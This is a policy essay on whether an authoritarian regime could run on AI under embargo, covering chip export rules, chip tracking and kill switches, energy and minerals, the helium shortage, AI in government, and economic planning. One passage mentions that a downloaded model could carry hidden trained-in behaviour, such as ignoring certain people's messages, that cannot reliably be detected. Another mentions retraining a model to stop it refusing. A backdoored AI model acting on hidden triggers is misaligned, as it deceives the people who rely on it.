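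The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That many chips can run a good model for many users but are far too few to train a leading one. Data centres already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there.

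The United States can add countries to the embargo list when it objects to how their rulers govern. It added Nicaragua in 2024, after President Daniel Ortega's government jailed and exiled many of its opponents. A regime that took power unlawfully could soon face the same restrictions on its companies.

Moonshot responded within days by dropping a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Unnamed people familiar with the company told Reuters that losing all its overseas computing power could lengthen the interval between its major releases from six months to a year or more (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). If each release brought the same improvement as before and rivals kept their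 pace, a one-year interval would put Moonshot another six months behind every year.

That is a forecast made a week after the rule took effect, and the company may find other chips. Still, it suggests that losing foreign computing power would slow a capable developer without stopping it, and Moonshot's existing models would keep working.

### Chips that report their location

Exporters have much less control over chips that a state has already installed. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some way of checking whether anyone has smuggled exported AI chips elsewhere. The options include inspections, statements from the owner and signals from the chip itself.

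Timing a signal to a chip and back shows the farthest away the chip could be. A server at a known location sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip sends back an answer that only it can sign. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot make it travel faster. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated such a system on H100s.

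The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

A House committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Congressional leaders have since agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The final text was still pending in early December (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The package would also ban sales of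 Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

Location checks would do little to stop a regime that had seized power at home, because its chips would still be where the exporter had agreed to send them. To stop the regime using them, the exporter would need a kill switch that could disable them remotely. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill of that name, claims the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the passage it quotes says only that the law does not require them. Nvidia has said it doesn't want kill switches in its chips.

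A government could block a kill-switch command by disconnecting its data centres from the internet. A proposed alternative, a licence that expires, would be harder to evade because the chip would slow down or stop unless it received a new signed permit every few months. This would turn a stock dependence into a flow dependence, since a regime could no longer count on using the chips it had already bought. The Chip Security Act does not require such licences, and many governments would be reluctant to buy chips that had them. But they would have few alternatives, because China makes too few AI chips to supply the rest of the world.

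### Would a downloaded model be enough?

A ruler who mainly wants to watch and tax the population may not need the best AI. China was running large networks of face-recognition cameras before chatbots became popular. Language models mainly add the ability to read and summarise enormous quantities of text, which open-weight models already do well. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American systems despite the company's limited computing power.

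A rough calculation suggests that this might take only a few hundred chips. Suppose a regime wants a model to read 10,000 words a day of messages and transcribed calls for each of ten million people. That is about 130 billion tokens a day, or 1.5 million a second. Figures that DeepSeek published in 2025 imply that a chip of the H100's generation can read about 4,000 tokens a second with a large open-weight model, so the regime would need just under 400 chips. The November rule lets a foreign data centre provide about twice that many to Chinese companies without a licence. If the regime started with 1,000 chips and lost a tenth of those remaining each year, it would still have enough after nine years.

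A larger model would need more chips, and so would transcribing the calls, but even ten times as many would be a small purchase for a government. The regime could also retrain a downloaded model to stop it refusing requests, which a customer of a foreign service usually cannot do.

This is a good argument about surveillance and routine paperwork, but a weaker one about security. How good a cyberdefence has to be depends on the attacker's AI. Leicht makes this point about finance and other forms of direct competition as well. A regime with a two-year-old model might be able to read all its citizens' messages and still be unable to protect its own files from exiles or foreign spies with newer systems.

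A regime would also have trouble checking a model it had downloaded. The developer could have trained it to behave differently in certain situations, for instance to overlook messages from particular people, and nobody has a reliable way to find such hidden behaviour.

A regime also cannot be sure that new open-weight models will keep coming. Leicht thinks Chinese companies seem to be moving away from releasing them. The companies that still release them also rely on American technology. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand and of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. But the Business Times report gives some support to the broader claim that Chinese developers depend on American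 models. One of its sources said better safeguards against distillation had helped delay the next flagship model from Z.AI, another Chinese developer.

A state that relies on open-weight models can therefore keep the models it has, but further improvements may depend on chips and models that the United States is trying to restrict.

### What a delay costs

A delay of some months hardly matters to a ruler's hold on power if opponents at home have no better AI. Even a model that never improved could go on sorting informers' reports for years. The danger is greater if the regime replaces its human guards with machines, because an enemy with newer AI might find a way to disable all the machines at once.

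Upkeep by definition requires only today's level of AI, so a downloaded model is enough as long as the chips last. The regime would still need to fix security flaws as attackers found them, and an old model might eventually be unable to keep up with new attacks.

When a country gets new AI models late, it falls further behind its rivals the faster they grow. Suppose it gets every new model six months late and its output follows the same path as its rivals', six months behind. If rivals grow 3 percent a year, its output is about 1.5 percent lower than theirs. If their output doubles every year, as in Binder's model of full automation, its output is 29 percent lower. A country that gets no new models falls another year behind every year.

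Leicht argues that middle powers, rich countries without frontier AI, could make this gap permanent by trying to become self-sufficient. A government that forced its companies to use inferior domestic AI would raise their costs. It would then have to protect those companies, and later their customers, from foreign competitors. South Korea and Taiwan sheltered their industries and successfully reopened them, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time. A country without leading AI would probably grow more slowly than the leaders, so reopening would become more painful each year.

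The argument depends on AI continuing to advance quickly and on most of the gains going to whoever has the best models. If open-weight models stay only a few months behind, most countries could keep the gap small without an American supplier. Leicht also makes an exception for countries that the AI leaders cannot easily replace, such as the Netherlands with its lithography machines and South Korea with its memory chips. He accepts that a country that closed itself off might be stable and even keep growing. That would be a poor result for its citizens, but it might satisfy a ruler who only wanted to stay in office.

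Leicht suggests that middle powers offer land and electricity for American-owned data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to the models that run there. He argues that the United States would be reluctant to break such a deal because it would lose computing power it had already paid for. If someone then seized power in the host country, they could send soldiers into the data centre, but the American company could delete its models and lock the servers from abroad. If the regime's engineers unlocked even 1 percent of the chips in a data centre with 100,000 chips, they could run a downloaded model on those 1,000, more than twice as many as the surveillance system described above would need.

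## Could it find its energy and raw materials at home?

A thousand AI chips and their servers need about 1.5 megawatts of electricity, which one large diesel generator can supply. The generator would burn about 9,000 litres of fuel a day, which a road tanker could supply with one delivery every three or four days. Even a poor state with hostile neighbours could probably smuggle in that much, so a lack of energy would not stop a ruler from running a surveillance system of that size. A self-sufficient industrial economy would need far more energy, along with dozens of metals that few countries mine and even fewer refine.

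### What the Earth holds and what one country can use

Binder calculated how fast an automated economy could grow and found that the supply of metals would hardly slow it. Mining is about 1 percent of American output and, by his estimate, 4 percent of the supply chain behind new buildings and machines, so its costs could rise a lot without slowing growth much.

Those costs rise mainly because miners use up the best ores first. If the share of metal in the ore halves, they have to dig and crush twice as much rock for the same amount of metal. Copper ore averaged about 2 percent copper in 1900 and about 0.5 percent today. In a world economy five times the present size, miners would be mining ore with 0.25 percent copper and would need twice as much equipment per tonne of metal. On Binder's figures, poorer ores of all kinds would add only about eight days to a doubling time of ten and a half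 months.

Copper might become a limit in an economy ten times the present size. In rock that contains less than about 0.1 percent copper, the metal no longer forms grains that a mill can separate, and extracting it would take perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could then replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminium cable is thicker than a copper one that carries the same current, but it weighs half as much. Aluminium is also abundant, making up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust.

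Oil would run short much sooner. The world has extracted about half of the oil it can recover, and roughly 1.5 trillion barrels remain. Binder estimates that building a second set of the world's factories, roads and machines with today's methods would take 700 billion to a trillion barrels. An economy five times the present size would need more oil than exists. Gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal would last longer, though burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

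A fast-growing economy would therefore have to run mostly on electricity, and Binder finds that this slows its growth. A later calculation leaves out buildings and equipment that exist only for human workers. In that calculation, an economy using today's fuels could double in about seven months. One relying on today's solar panels would take about seventeen months, because panels cost more to build per unit of energy than oil wells and gas plants.

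Binder's depletion estimates count the whole world's deposits together. A closed country has only its own deposits, and can use only the metals that its own plants can separate. Gallium, a soft metal used in radar, lasers and some fast chips, shows that a metal can be abundant worldwide without being produced in a country that uses it. According to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a chapter of the official American mineral statistics, the world's bauxite (the ore of aluminium) contains more than a million tonnes of gallium, enough for over a thousand years of production at the 2025 rate. The United States used about 19 tonnes in 2025, yet no American plant has produced new gallium from ore since 1987.

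Gallium usually comes from bauxite, but most American bauxite contains too much silica for aluminium plants to use. Some American zinc ores contain up to 50 grams of gallium per tonne, though no plant in the country extracts the metal. At that concentration, about 400,000 tonnes of ore would hold a year's supply, but a refinery would recover only part of it.

### Which countries can fuel themselves?

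The table shows the position of six large economies before the war with Iran began in 2026.

| Country | Trade in energy | Hardest gap to fill |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Net exporter of oil, gas and coal | Large transformers, enriched uranium |
| Russia | Large net exporter | Large gas turbines |
| China | Imports about 70 percent of its oil and 40 percent of its gas, but mines about nine tenths of its coal | Oil |
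| India | Imports nearly nine tenths of its oil and about half its gas | Oil and gas |
| Germany | Imports about two thirds of its energy | Oil and gas |
| Japan | Imports nearly all its oil, gas and coal | Almost every fuel |

AI itself has so far added little to a large state's energy needs. The International Energy Agency estimated that all data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's total. In the United States the share was above 4 percent. If China had the equivalent of 5 million H100 chips, and its chips were as efficient as H100s, they would use around 66 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1 percent of the country's electricity. Chinese chips are less efficient, but even if they used three times as much electricity, the share would be about 2 percent. Expanding computing capacity is harder than maintaining it, since the agency expected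 data centres to more than double their electricity use by 2030.

China's coal would keep its power stations running without imports, so an oil embargo would mainly hurt its lorries, ships, aircraft and chemical plants. Around half the new cars sold in China are now electric, which reduces that weakness every year. China also makes some liquid fuel from coal, as Germany did in the Second World War. South Africa did the same on a large scale under the apartheid-era oil embargo, though it also kept buying oil secretly. Japan has hardly any coal left to mine, so without imported fuel it would depend on its reactors, dams and solar panels.

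A country with plenty of fuel can still lack the equipment to turn it into electricity. GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan make most of the world's large gas turbines, and customers who ordered in 2025 often had to wait years. The United States imports about four fifths of its large power transformers, which change voltage so that electricity can travel long distances. Only one American company makes the special steel for their cores. China makes its own transformers, as well as more than four fifths of the world's solar panels and nearly all the silicon wafers inside them.

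### Imported fuel and imported panels

Suppose a state without fuel of its own wants a steady gigawatt of electricity, enough for several hundred thousand AI chips. A gas plant of that size would need about fifteen tanker loads of liquefied natural gas (LNG) a year. If the sellers stopped deliveries, the plant would use up its stored gas and shut down, probably within weeks.

The same state could instead import about 5 gigawatts of solar panels, since a panel in a sunny country produces on average about a fifth of its maximum power. It would also need batteries for the night. After twenty years the panels would still produce around nine tenths of their original output. The batteries, and the inverters that convert the panels' current for the grid, would need replacing after perhaps ten to fifteen years. An embargo on this equipment would therefore take more than a decade to reduce the state's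 electricity supply as much as a fuel embargo does in weeks.

A government can build such a stock quickly while trade is still open. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of Chinese solar panels in 2024 alone, equal to more than a third of the capacity of its grid's power stations. A state can also stockpile nuclear fuel, since a reactor typically refuels every eighteen months to two years and several years' worth of fuel fits in one building.

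Imported solar equipment, unlike fuel, can be vulnerable to remote shutdown. Many inverters connect to their manufacturer over the internet, and in November 2024 someone in China remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere. A government could disconnect its inverters from the internet, just as it could disconnect AI chips from a foreign kill switch, but it would have to do so before the seller turned hostile.

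Solar panels bought before an embargo would let a state maintain its current power supply for years, but not expand it. If its rivals' electricity supply doubled, it would need twice as many panels to keep up. China could make the extra panels itself. The United States assembles panels but imports many of the cells, and a small state would have to build an industry from nothing.

### What the United States and China import

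The United States relied entirely on imports for 16 minerals in 2025, and for more than half its consumption of 54 minerals, up from 46 the year before. These figures come from the official tables, as summarized by the National Mining Association, which represents American mining companies. *US mineral supply chains remain exposed to China chokehold* lists the 16, which include gallium, natural graphite for batteries, manganese for steel, and fluorspar, the source of the acids and gases that chip plants use for cleaning and etching. Yttrium, also on the list, protects turbine blades from heat and the inside of etching machines from corrosion.

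China supplies 70 percent of American imports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals, some of which are used in motor magnets. China's true share may be higher, because trade figures record the last country to process a material. The US Geological Survey's *Rare Earths* (2026) notes that material imported from Estonia, Japan and Malaysia was made from concentrates and chemicals produced in Australia, China and elsewhere.

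American geology is not the main reason for this dependence. In the mid-1990s the United States was the leading producer of lithium and a close second to China in rare earths, according to USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026*. World production of rare earths has since grown sixfold, and most of the new mines and refineries opened in China, where they often had state support and sold at prices Western companies could not match.

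China is the largest refiner of most metals but lacks enough ore of its own. Its customs service recorded imports of 1.24 billion tonnes of iron ore in 2024, about four fifths of what its steelworks needed, along with 28 million tonnes of copper ore and concentrate and 159 million tonnes of bauxite. Most of the bauxite came from Guinea. Even China's near-monopoly on gallium, a by-product of its aluminium industry, therefore depends partly on foreign ore.

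The United States could cheaply stockpile many of the metals it lacks because it uses so little of them. Ten years of American gallium consumption, or 190 tonnes, would cost about $110 million at the 2025 import price, though buying that much, a fifth of the world's annual output, would push up the price. In early 2026 the American government announced Project Vault, a stockpile of rare earths, lithium, nickel and similar metals, according to USGS (2026). China could not store ten years of iron ore, which would come to more than 12 billion tonnes, but it could melt down scrap from the enormous amount of steel it has already made and postpone new construction.

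### China's export controls as a test

Chinese plants produce 99 percent of the world's new gallium. China began to require licences for gallium exports in August 2023 and banned exports to the United States in December 2024. Even so, American consumption did not fall, and Schnebele estimates that American imports of the metal more than doubled in 2025, from 11 to 25 tonnes, at a price about 30 percent higher.

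Producers outside China made only about 9 tonnes of new gallium in 2025, mostly in Russia and Japan, so most of the American imports must have come from stocks, recycled scrap, or Chinese gallium that passed through other countries. American companies got around the ban without replacing China as a producer. Anyone trying to isolate an AI-empowered regime would find a similar ban hard to enforce, since a few tonnes of a valuable metal are easy to move through intermediaries.

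The world could also rebuild gallium production outside China fairly quickly. Other countries have idle or little-used plants that could make around 100 tonnes a year, several times what the United States needs. But these are in places such as Germany, Kazakhstan and South Korea, so they would help a country on good terms with them more than a closed one. The US government promised up to $6 million for research in September 2025 and $29.9 million in November for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that will recover gallium from industrial waste.

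China's controls on rare earths did more damage. The licence rules of April 2025 covered seven of these metals and the magnets that contain them. By May China's magnet exports had fallen by about three quarters from a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it had run out of magnets, and several European parts makers stopped production lines. China approved more licences after talks with the United States in June, and exports recovered over the summer. In October it announced much broader controls, including on foreign goods that contained small amounts of Chinese rare earths, but in November it suspended both these controls and the gallium ban for a year.

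Volume and variety probably explain the difference between the two cases. Industry uses thousands of tonnes of magnets and often needs a particular shape and grade for each motor, while one kilogram of refined gallium is much like another.

Other producers had started to respond before China eased the controls. In May 2025 the Australian company Lynas became the first company outside China to commercially produce dysprosium, which helps magnets withstand heat, at its plant in Malaysia, but it had been preparing for years. In July the American government bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the country's main rare-earth mine, and guaranteed a minimum price for its products. The company planned to open a large new magnet plant in 2028. After China interrupted Japan's rare-earth supplies in 2010, Japan took more than a decade to reduce the Chinese share of its rare-earth imports from about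 90 percent to about 60 percent.

Carmakers ran short of magnets within two months, and even a rich country with a working mine needed at least three years to build a large magnet industry. A regime that expected an embargo would need a stockpile to last those years.

### The Strait of Hormuz and the helium shortage

In March 2026 Iranian forces struck two Qatari gas plants, and the Strait of Hormuz, through which Qatar ships its gas, closed to most traffic. According to CBS News' *It's not just oil*, Qatar had supplied about a third of the world's helium, a by-product of natural gas, but stopped production that month. Trivium China's *Beyond export controls* reported that repairs could take three to five years.

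Chip plants use helium to carry heat away from wafers, and it has no affordable substitute. In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), the physicist Moses Chan estimates that neon, another unreactive gas, might cost 10,000 times as much. The helium shortage was a rare natural experiment in which the chip industry suddenly lost a large share of a critical input.

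Taiwan was the most exposed of the large helium buyers. In 2025, Qatar supplied nearly 88 percent of its imports of rare gases, which include helium, up from 46 percent four years earlier, as Hsiao reported in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026).

Forecasters disagreed about how much the loss of Qatari helium would affect chipmaking. On 21 March, Chan (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* that shortages would start to have an effect within weeks and threaten the chip supply chains behind the AI boom. Ten days later, the industry analyst Hutcheson (2026) predicted in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect* that the effect on chip sales would most likely be insignificant. Oxford Economics (2026), in *Chip sector has enough helium, for now*, also expected no severe disruption, but warned that in a long war a single missing input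 could stop an entire production line.

Hutcheson was right about the first months. His May update, *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (2026), found no measurable effect on chip sales or production. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reported that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had still avoided broad disruption by the end of July. In November about 30 percent of the world's helium supply was still missing, but a chemist who spoke to Marketplace had not heard of any chip plant closing.

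Taiwan's factories produced more than ever. Their output of electronic components was 25 percent higher in October than a year earlier, and 22 percent higher over the first ten months of the year, according to 何's *AI需求強勁發威 臺灣工業生產指數連32黑翻紅創連32紅* (2026). 張's *〈工業生產指數〉連31紅！工業與製造業生產指數雙創新高 估10月續紅* (2026) lists the production of chips on large wafers and of memory among the main causes of September's growth. Chen's *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (2026) reports that worldwide chip sales also reached a record $517.7 billion in the third quarter, though part of that increase reflects higher prices. Output might have grown even faster with normal helium supplies, but the shortage did not make it fall.

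Several buffers protected the industry. The helium market had a surplus when the war began, according to Scientific American. Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (2026) reported that South Korea had enough helium to last until at least June and that its companies paid extra for more, mainly from the United States. Chipmakers use only about a quarter of the world's helium and can pay far more for it than most other customers, so they could keep their plants running while others went short. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, expected the extra cost to cut its profit margin by about half a percentage point.

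Recycling made these supplies last longer. Hutcheson reports that TSMC recovers 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses. A plant that recovers 80 percent has to replace only a fifth of what it uses, so a stock that would otherwise last six weeks lasts thirty. At 90 percent, it lasts more than a year.

Buying from another seller helped most, as it had when Germany lost Russian gas. By July the United States had become the largest source of helium and other rare gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Asian chipmakers now depend heavily on one country again. An American regime could threaten to withhold helium from the plants that make its own AI chips, but withholding it would hurt both sides.

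China, which imports most of its helium, responded by temporarily banning helium exports on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, interpreted the ban as a sign that the government did not expect the supply risks to ease soon. So even a government that is not hostile may stop exporting in a crisis to protect its own industry.

A closed country could still recycle helium, take it from hospitals and laboratories, and draw on stocks, but it could not buy from a new supplier. Helium is also hard to store because the liquid slowly boils away, and shipping containers hold it for only about six weeks. A large reserve needs suitable underground rock. The United States sold its reserve in Texas in 2024, and China has never built one, according to Trivium China.

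North America supplied 46 percent of the world's helium in 2025, so an American regime could probably keep its chip plants supplied. The American government still put helium on its list of critical materials in October (St. John, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, 2026). A Chinese regime under embargo would depend on its small domestic production and on whether Russia, which has a large new helium plant in Siberia, kept selling to it. Taiwan and South Korea produce hardly any helium.

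### What can AI add?

AI can help a country find mineral deposits, but opening a mine takes much longer than finding a deposit. KoBold Metals, an American company, has used AI to map a rich copper deposit at Mingomba in Zambia. Earlier owners had discovered copper there, and KoBold does not expect to start production until the 2030s. According to S&P Global, mines that opened between 2020 and 2023 took an average of nearly 18 years to go from discovery to production. Construction accounts for only about three of those years, and surveys, permits and raising finance take up most of the rest. A ruler who ignored local objections and paid for mines from the treasury could move much faster, especially with automated drilling. Even with AI, though, a small state would be seriously limited by which minerals lie within its borders.

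New materials could matter more, because they might let a country do without a metal it lacks. The early predictions were impressive, but the materials actually produced were much less so. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted 380,000 stable crystals, and other laboratories had already made 736 of them independently. That year an automated laboratory in Berkeley reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days, but chemists who reanalysed its data concluded that none of them was new.

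In a project by Microsoft and an American government laboratory, AI and physics simulations narrowed 32 million candidate battery materials to 18 in about 80 hours. Researchers then made one of them and used it to power a small device. The material used up to 70 percent less lithium than comparable ones, and the work took less than nine months from the first calculations to the test. Today's models are far more capable than those behind these results, so the search for candidates should no longer be the slow part. Someone still has to make each material, check that it lasts for years, and build a factory that produces it by the tonne.

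Engineers can also avoid some materials by redesigning the product, and they have already done this without AI. BMW makes electric cars whose motors use copper coils instead of rare-earth magnets to create the magnetic field. This works in a car, which has room for a larger motor, but less well in a robot's finger. Cheap iron-based magnets store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy as the best rare-earth ones. A regime short of rare-earth magnets could therefore redesign its cars and pumps and save the magnets for robots. AI engineers could do much of the redesign within months, although factories would need new tools.

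Binder's solar power system, which he designed with help from an AI model, is a more ambitious example. Its panels would last only a year, so they could be extremely thin, and the complete system could take only about ten days to produce the energy used to make it, compared with about a year for today's panels. But the system has not been built, and its solar cells contain caesium, for which the United States relies entirely on imports. Binder thinks a version without caesium should be possible.

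Recycling would help a country that wants to maintain its economy far more than one that wants to grow. If output is constant and a country recovers nine tenths of the metal in its worn-out products, it has to mine or import only a tenth of the metal it uses. If output doubles every year and products last ten years, the products that wear out this year contain about a thousandth of the metal that new ones need. At that rate of growth, almost all the metal has to come from mines or abroad, however well AI sorts the scrap.

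## Could AI run the state and plan a closed economy?

A regime with enough fuel, metal and chips would still need people who can draw up a budget, run a tax office and buy medicines. Weak states often get some of this expertise from foreign advisers, aid agencies and contractors, who may leave soon after a coup. A closed country is also harder to administer, because it cannot relieve shortages with imports and someone has to decide how to ration scarce goods.

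### Advisers and the money behind them

Aid paid for about three quarters of Afghanistan's public spending in the years before the Taliban took power in August 2021, according to the World Bank. Donors then stopped paying, and within weeks the World Health Organization found that only 17 percent of the roughly 2,300 clinics and hospitals in the country's main health programme were fully working. Most of the doctors and nurses were Afghans, but they lacked wages and medical supplies. AI could have helped them diagnose patients and plan deliveries, but it could not have paid them or made the drugs.

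The previous government had a similar problem with its air force, because American contractors did much of the maintenance. When the contractors left in mid-2021, some tried to guide Afghan mechanics by video call. An AI system could give the same guidance at any hour and in any language, but the aircraft would still need spare parts.

The Taliban coped better without foreign experts than without foreign money. By 2022 they collected about as much revenue as the old government had, much of it from customs, yet the economy had shrunk by about a quarter in two years. Suppose a state gets three quarters of its budget from foreign aid, and a quarter of that aid pays for advice. If the aid stopped and AI supplied the advice free, the state would still lack 56 percent of its old budget.

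Foreign auditors would be harder to replace than foreign advisers. A donor pays an outside firm to check the accounts because the ruler doesn't control the firm, so an AI auditor that the ruler controls would not reassure the donor. For a regime that only wants advice, a downloaded model has the advantage that it keeps working after diplomatic relations end.

### What governments have handed to AI

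The United Arab Emirates has one of the most ambitious plans. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, would transform half of the government's sectors, services and processes within two years. In August work on the strategy had only reached an opening workshop for about 100 officials, according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The cabinet approved a strategy in late November. Gokulan reports in *UAE's next AI leap* that the government wants to train 80,000 employees, halve the time its operations take and improve the accuracy of its work by 90 percent. The announcement gave these targets but no measurements of what agents had achieved so far.

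Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, has a $3.5 billion plan to automate public services with AI (Rashid, 2026, *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services*). Its app, TAMM, already renews identity cards, books doctors and pays parking fines (Stanciuc, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's AI-native government runs daily life*). Other governments offered such services online before language models existed, so these services are little evidence that AI can replace officials. The emirate has also trained 95 percent of its workforce to use AI (Yovchev, 2026, *TAMM & AI in Government*), but that figure doesn't measure results. A deal with OpenAI is supposed to cut processing times from days to minutes (Essaid, 2026, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*). In the first pilot, AI checks applications to import food, and officials still make the final decision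 (Free Press Journal, *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*).

Albania went further symbolically in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, an AI system meant to take over public procurement (the state's buying of goods and services) and rid it of corruption. In 2026 Rama said the government was ready to start building the new procurement system. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Diella will collect companies' details from more than 40 public registers and help to draft specifications and assess bids, but people will make the decisions. As evidence of progress against corruption, Rama said the share of procurement procedures without open competition had fallen from 31 percent in 2012 to 2.4 percent, though this happened before the new system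 existed.

Neither country has become less dependent on foreigners by adopting AI. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among the UAE's partners. Albania is getting six months of technical support from UNOPS, the United Nations agency for projects and procurement, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. It needs foreign advisers to help prepare a system that might later replace some of them. Local control also brings problems. The Albanian agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders, according to an article by the journalists' network OCCRP, republished by 24 Orë.

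### The socialist calculation debate

Economists have argued for a century about whether a government could run an economy without markets. The debate began with prices. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a state that owned every mine and factory would have no market in goods such as concrete and coal, and therefore no meaningful prices for them. Suppose the state had to choose between a dam, which takes a lot of concrete, and a power station, which takes a lot of coal. In a market economy, engineers could compare the two projects' costs in money. Without prices, planners could count the tonnes of concrete and coal, but they could not tell which project used up less of what people valued.

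The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936–37) that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. A planning board would announce a price for every input and order managers to treat it as fixed. Managers would choose the cheapest combination of inputs and expand production until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would raise the price of coal if it ran short and lower the price if it piled up. Near the end of his life, Lange suggested that a computer could solve the whole set of equations in less than a second.

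Friedrich Hayek, a student of Mises's ideas, argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that this missed the main difficulty, which is that nobody has the data to put into the equations. A foreman knows which machine is about to fail, and a trader knows of a half-empty ship. Much of this knowledge is local and short-lived, and people could not put some of it into words. Prices let people act on this knowledge without reporting it. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users everywhere use less tin, though most never learn why the price rose.

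Closing the borders makes Mises's problem slightly worse. A socialist state surrounded by market economies can use their prices as a guide. A closed country can still look up the price of copper in London, but that price does not reflect how scarce copper is at home.

### A plan with one missing part

An input-output table shows what planners can do with good data. A small economy with power stations, steelworks and farms, for example, might make everything itself except the spare parts for its power stations.

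| Product | To power stations | To steelworks | To farms | To households and builders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Steel | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Food | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Imported parts | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A planner can work out how much of each good to produce by starting with what households and builders want, which is 60 units of power, 30 of steel and 100 of food. Making those goods takes another 32 units of power and 16 of steel. Making that extra power and steel takes a further 6.4 units of power and 3.2 of steel, and the additions keep shrinking. After three rounds of additions, the planner has counted 99.7 of the 100 units of power needed in total.

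Suppose an embargo halves the supply of parts, so the power stations can produce only 50 units. If every user took the same cut, food production would halve too. A planner could avoid that by putting food first and giving the farms all the power and steel they needed.

| Imported parts | Power made | Steel made | Food made | Power left for households | Steel left for builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
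| 10 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| 5 | 50 | 15 | 100 | 24 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a quarter of the parts, the country could still feed itself, but its people would have no lighting and could build nothing. With no parts, all three industries would stop once the stock ran out, even though only one of them uses the parts. Better planning would then not help unless engineers found a way to make the parts or do without them.

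A regime could plan in this way without abolishing markets. During the Second World War, the United States controlled much of its war production by rationing only steel, copper and aluminium. Officials allotted these metals to military programmes and essential industries, while companies still bought most other goods with money. An AI-empowered regime could similarly ration a few dozen critical imports and leave goods and services such as bread and haircuts to the market. This would require far less information than planning the whole economy, which Mises and Hayek criticised.

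### Has AI changed the debate?

Computing power was once a serious obstacle to a complete plan. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), considered an economy with about 12 million products, a figure commonly given for the Soviet Union. A desktop computer could solve a planning problem with that many variables in a few minutes. But a plan that also decides where each product goes, among a thousand places, has about 12 billion variables, and the computation required grows with roughly the 3.5th power of the number of variables. Even if the smaller problem took one second, the larger one would take about a thousand years.

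The obstacle is smaller now. Checking that a plan balances is much easier than finding the best one. If each of 12 million products needs 100 others, the table of inputs has 1.2 billion entries. One H100 chip could hold them in memory and run a hundred rounds of the calculation above within seconds. Newer methods can also find the best solution to some problems with billions of entries, though real factories have start-up costs and all-or-nothing choices that these methods handle badly.

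Hayek's objection was about knowledge, and AI might help here too. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that AI could make central control more efficient than scattered decision-making, because machines learn better when more data is gathered in one place. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) makes a more careful version of the argument, mainly about companies. AI can turn what workers know into data that others can use, and it lets a head office process far more of that data. Both changes weaken the case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot.

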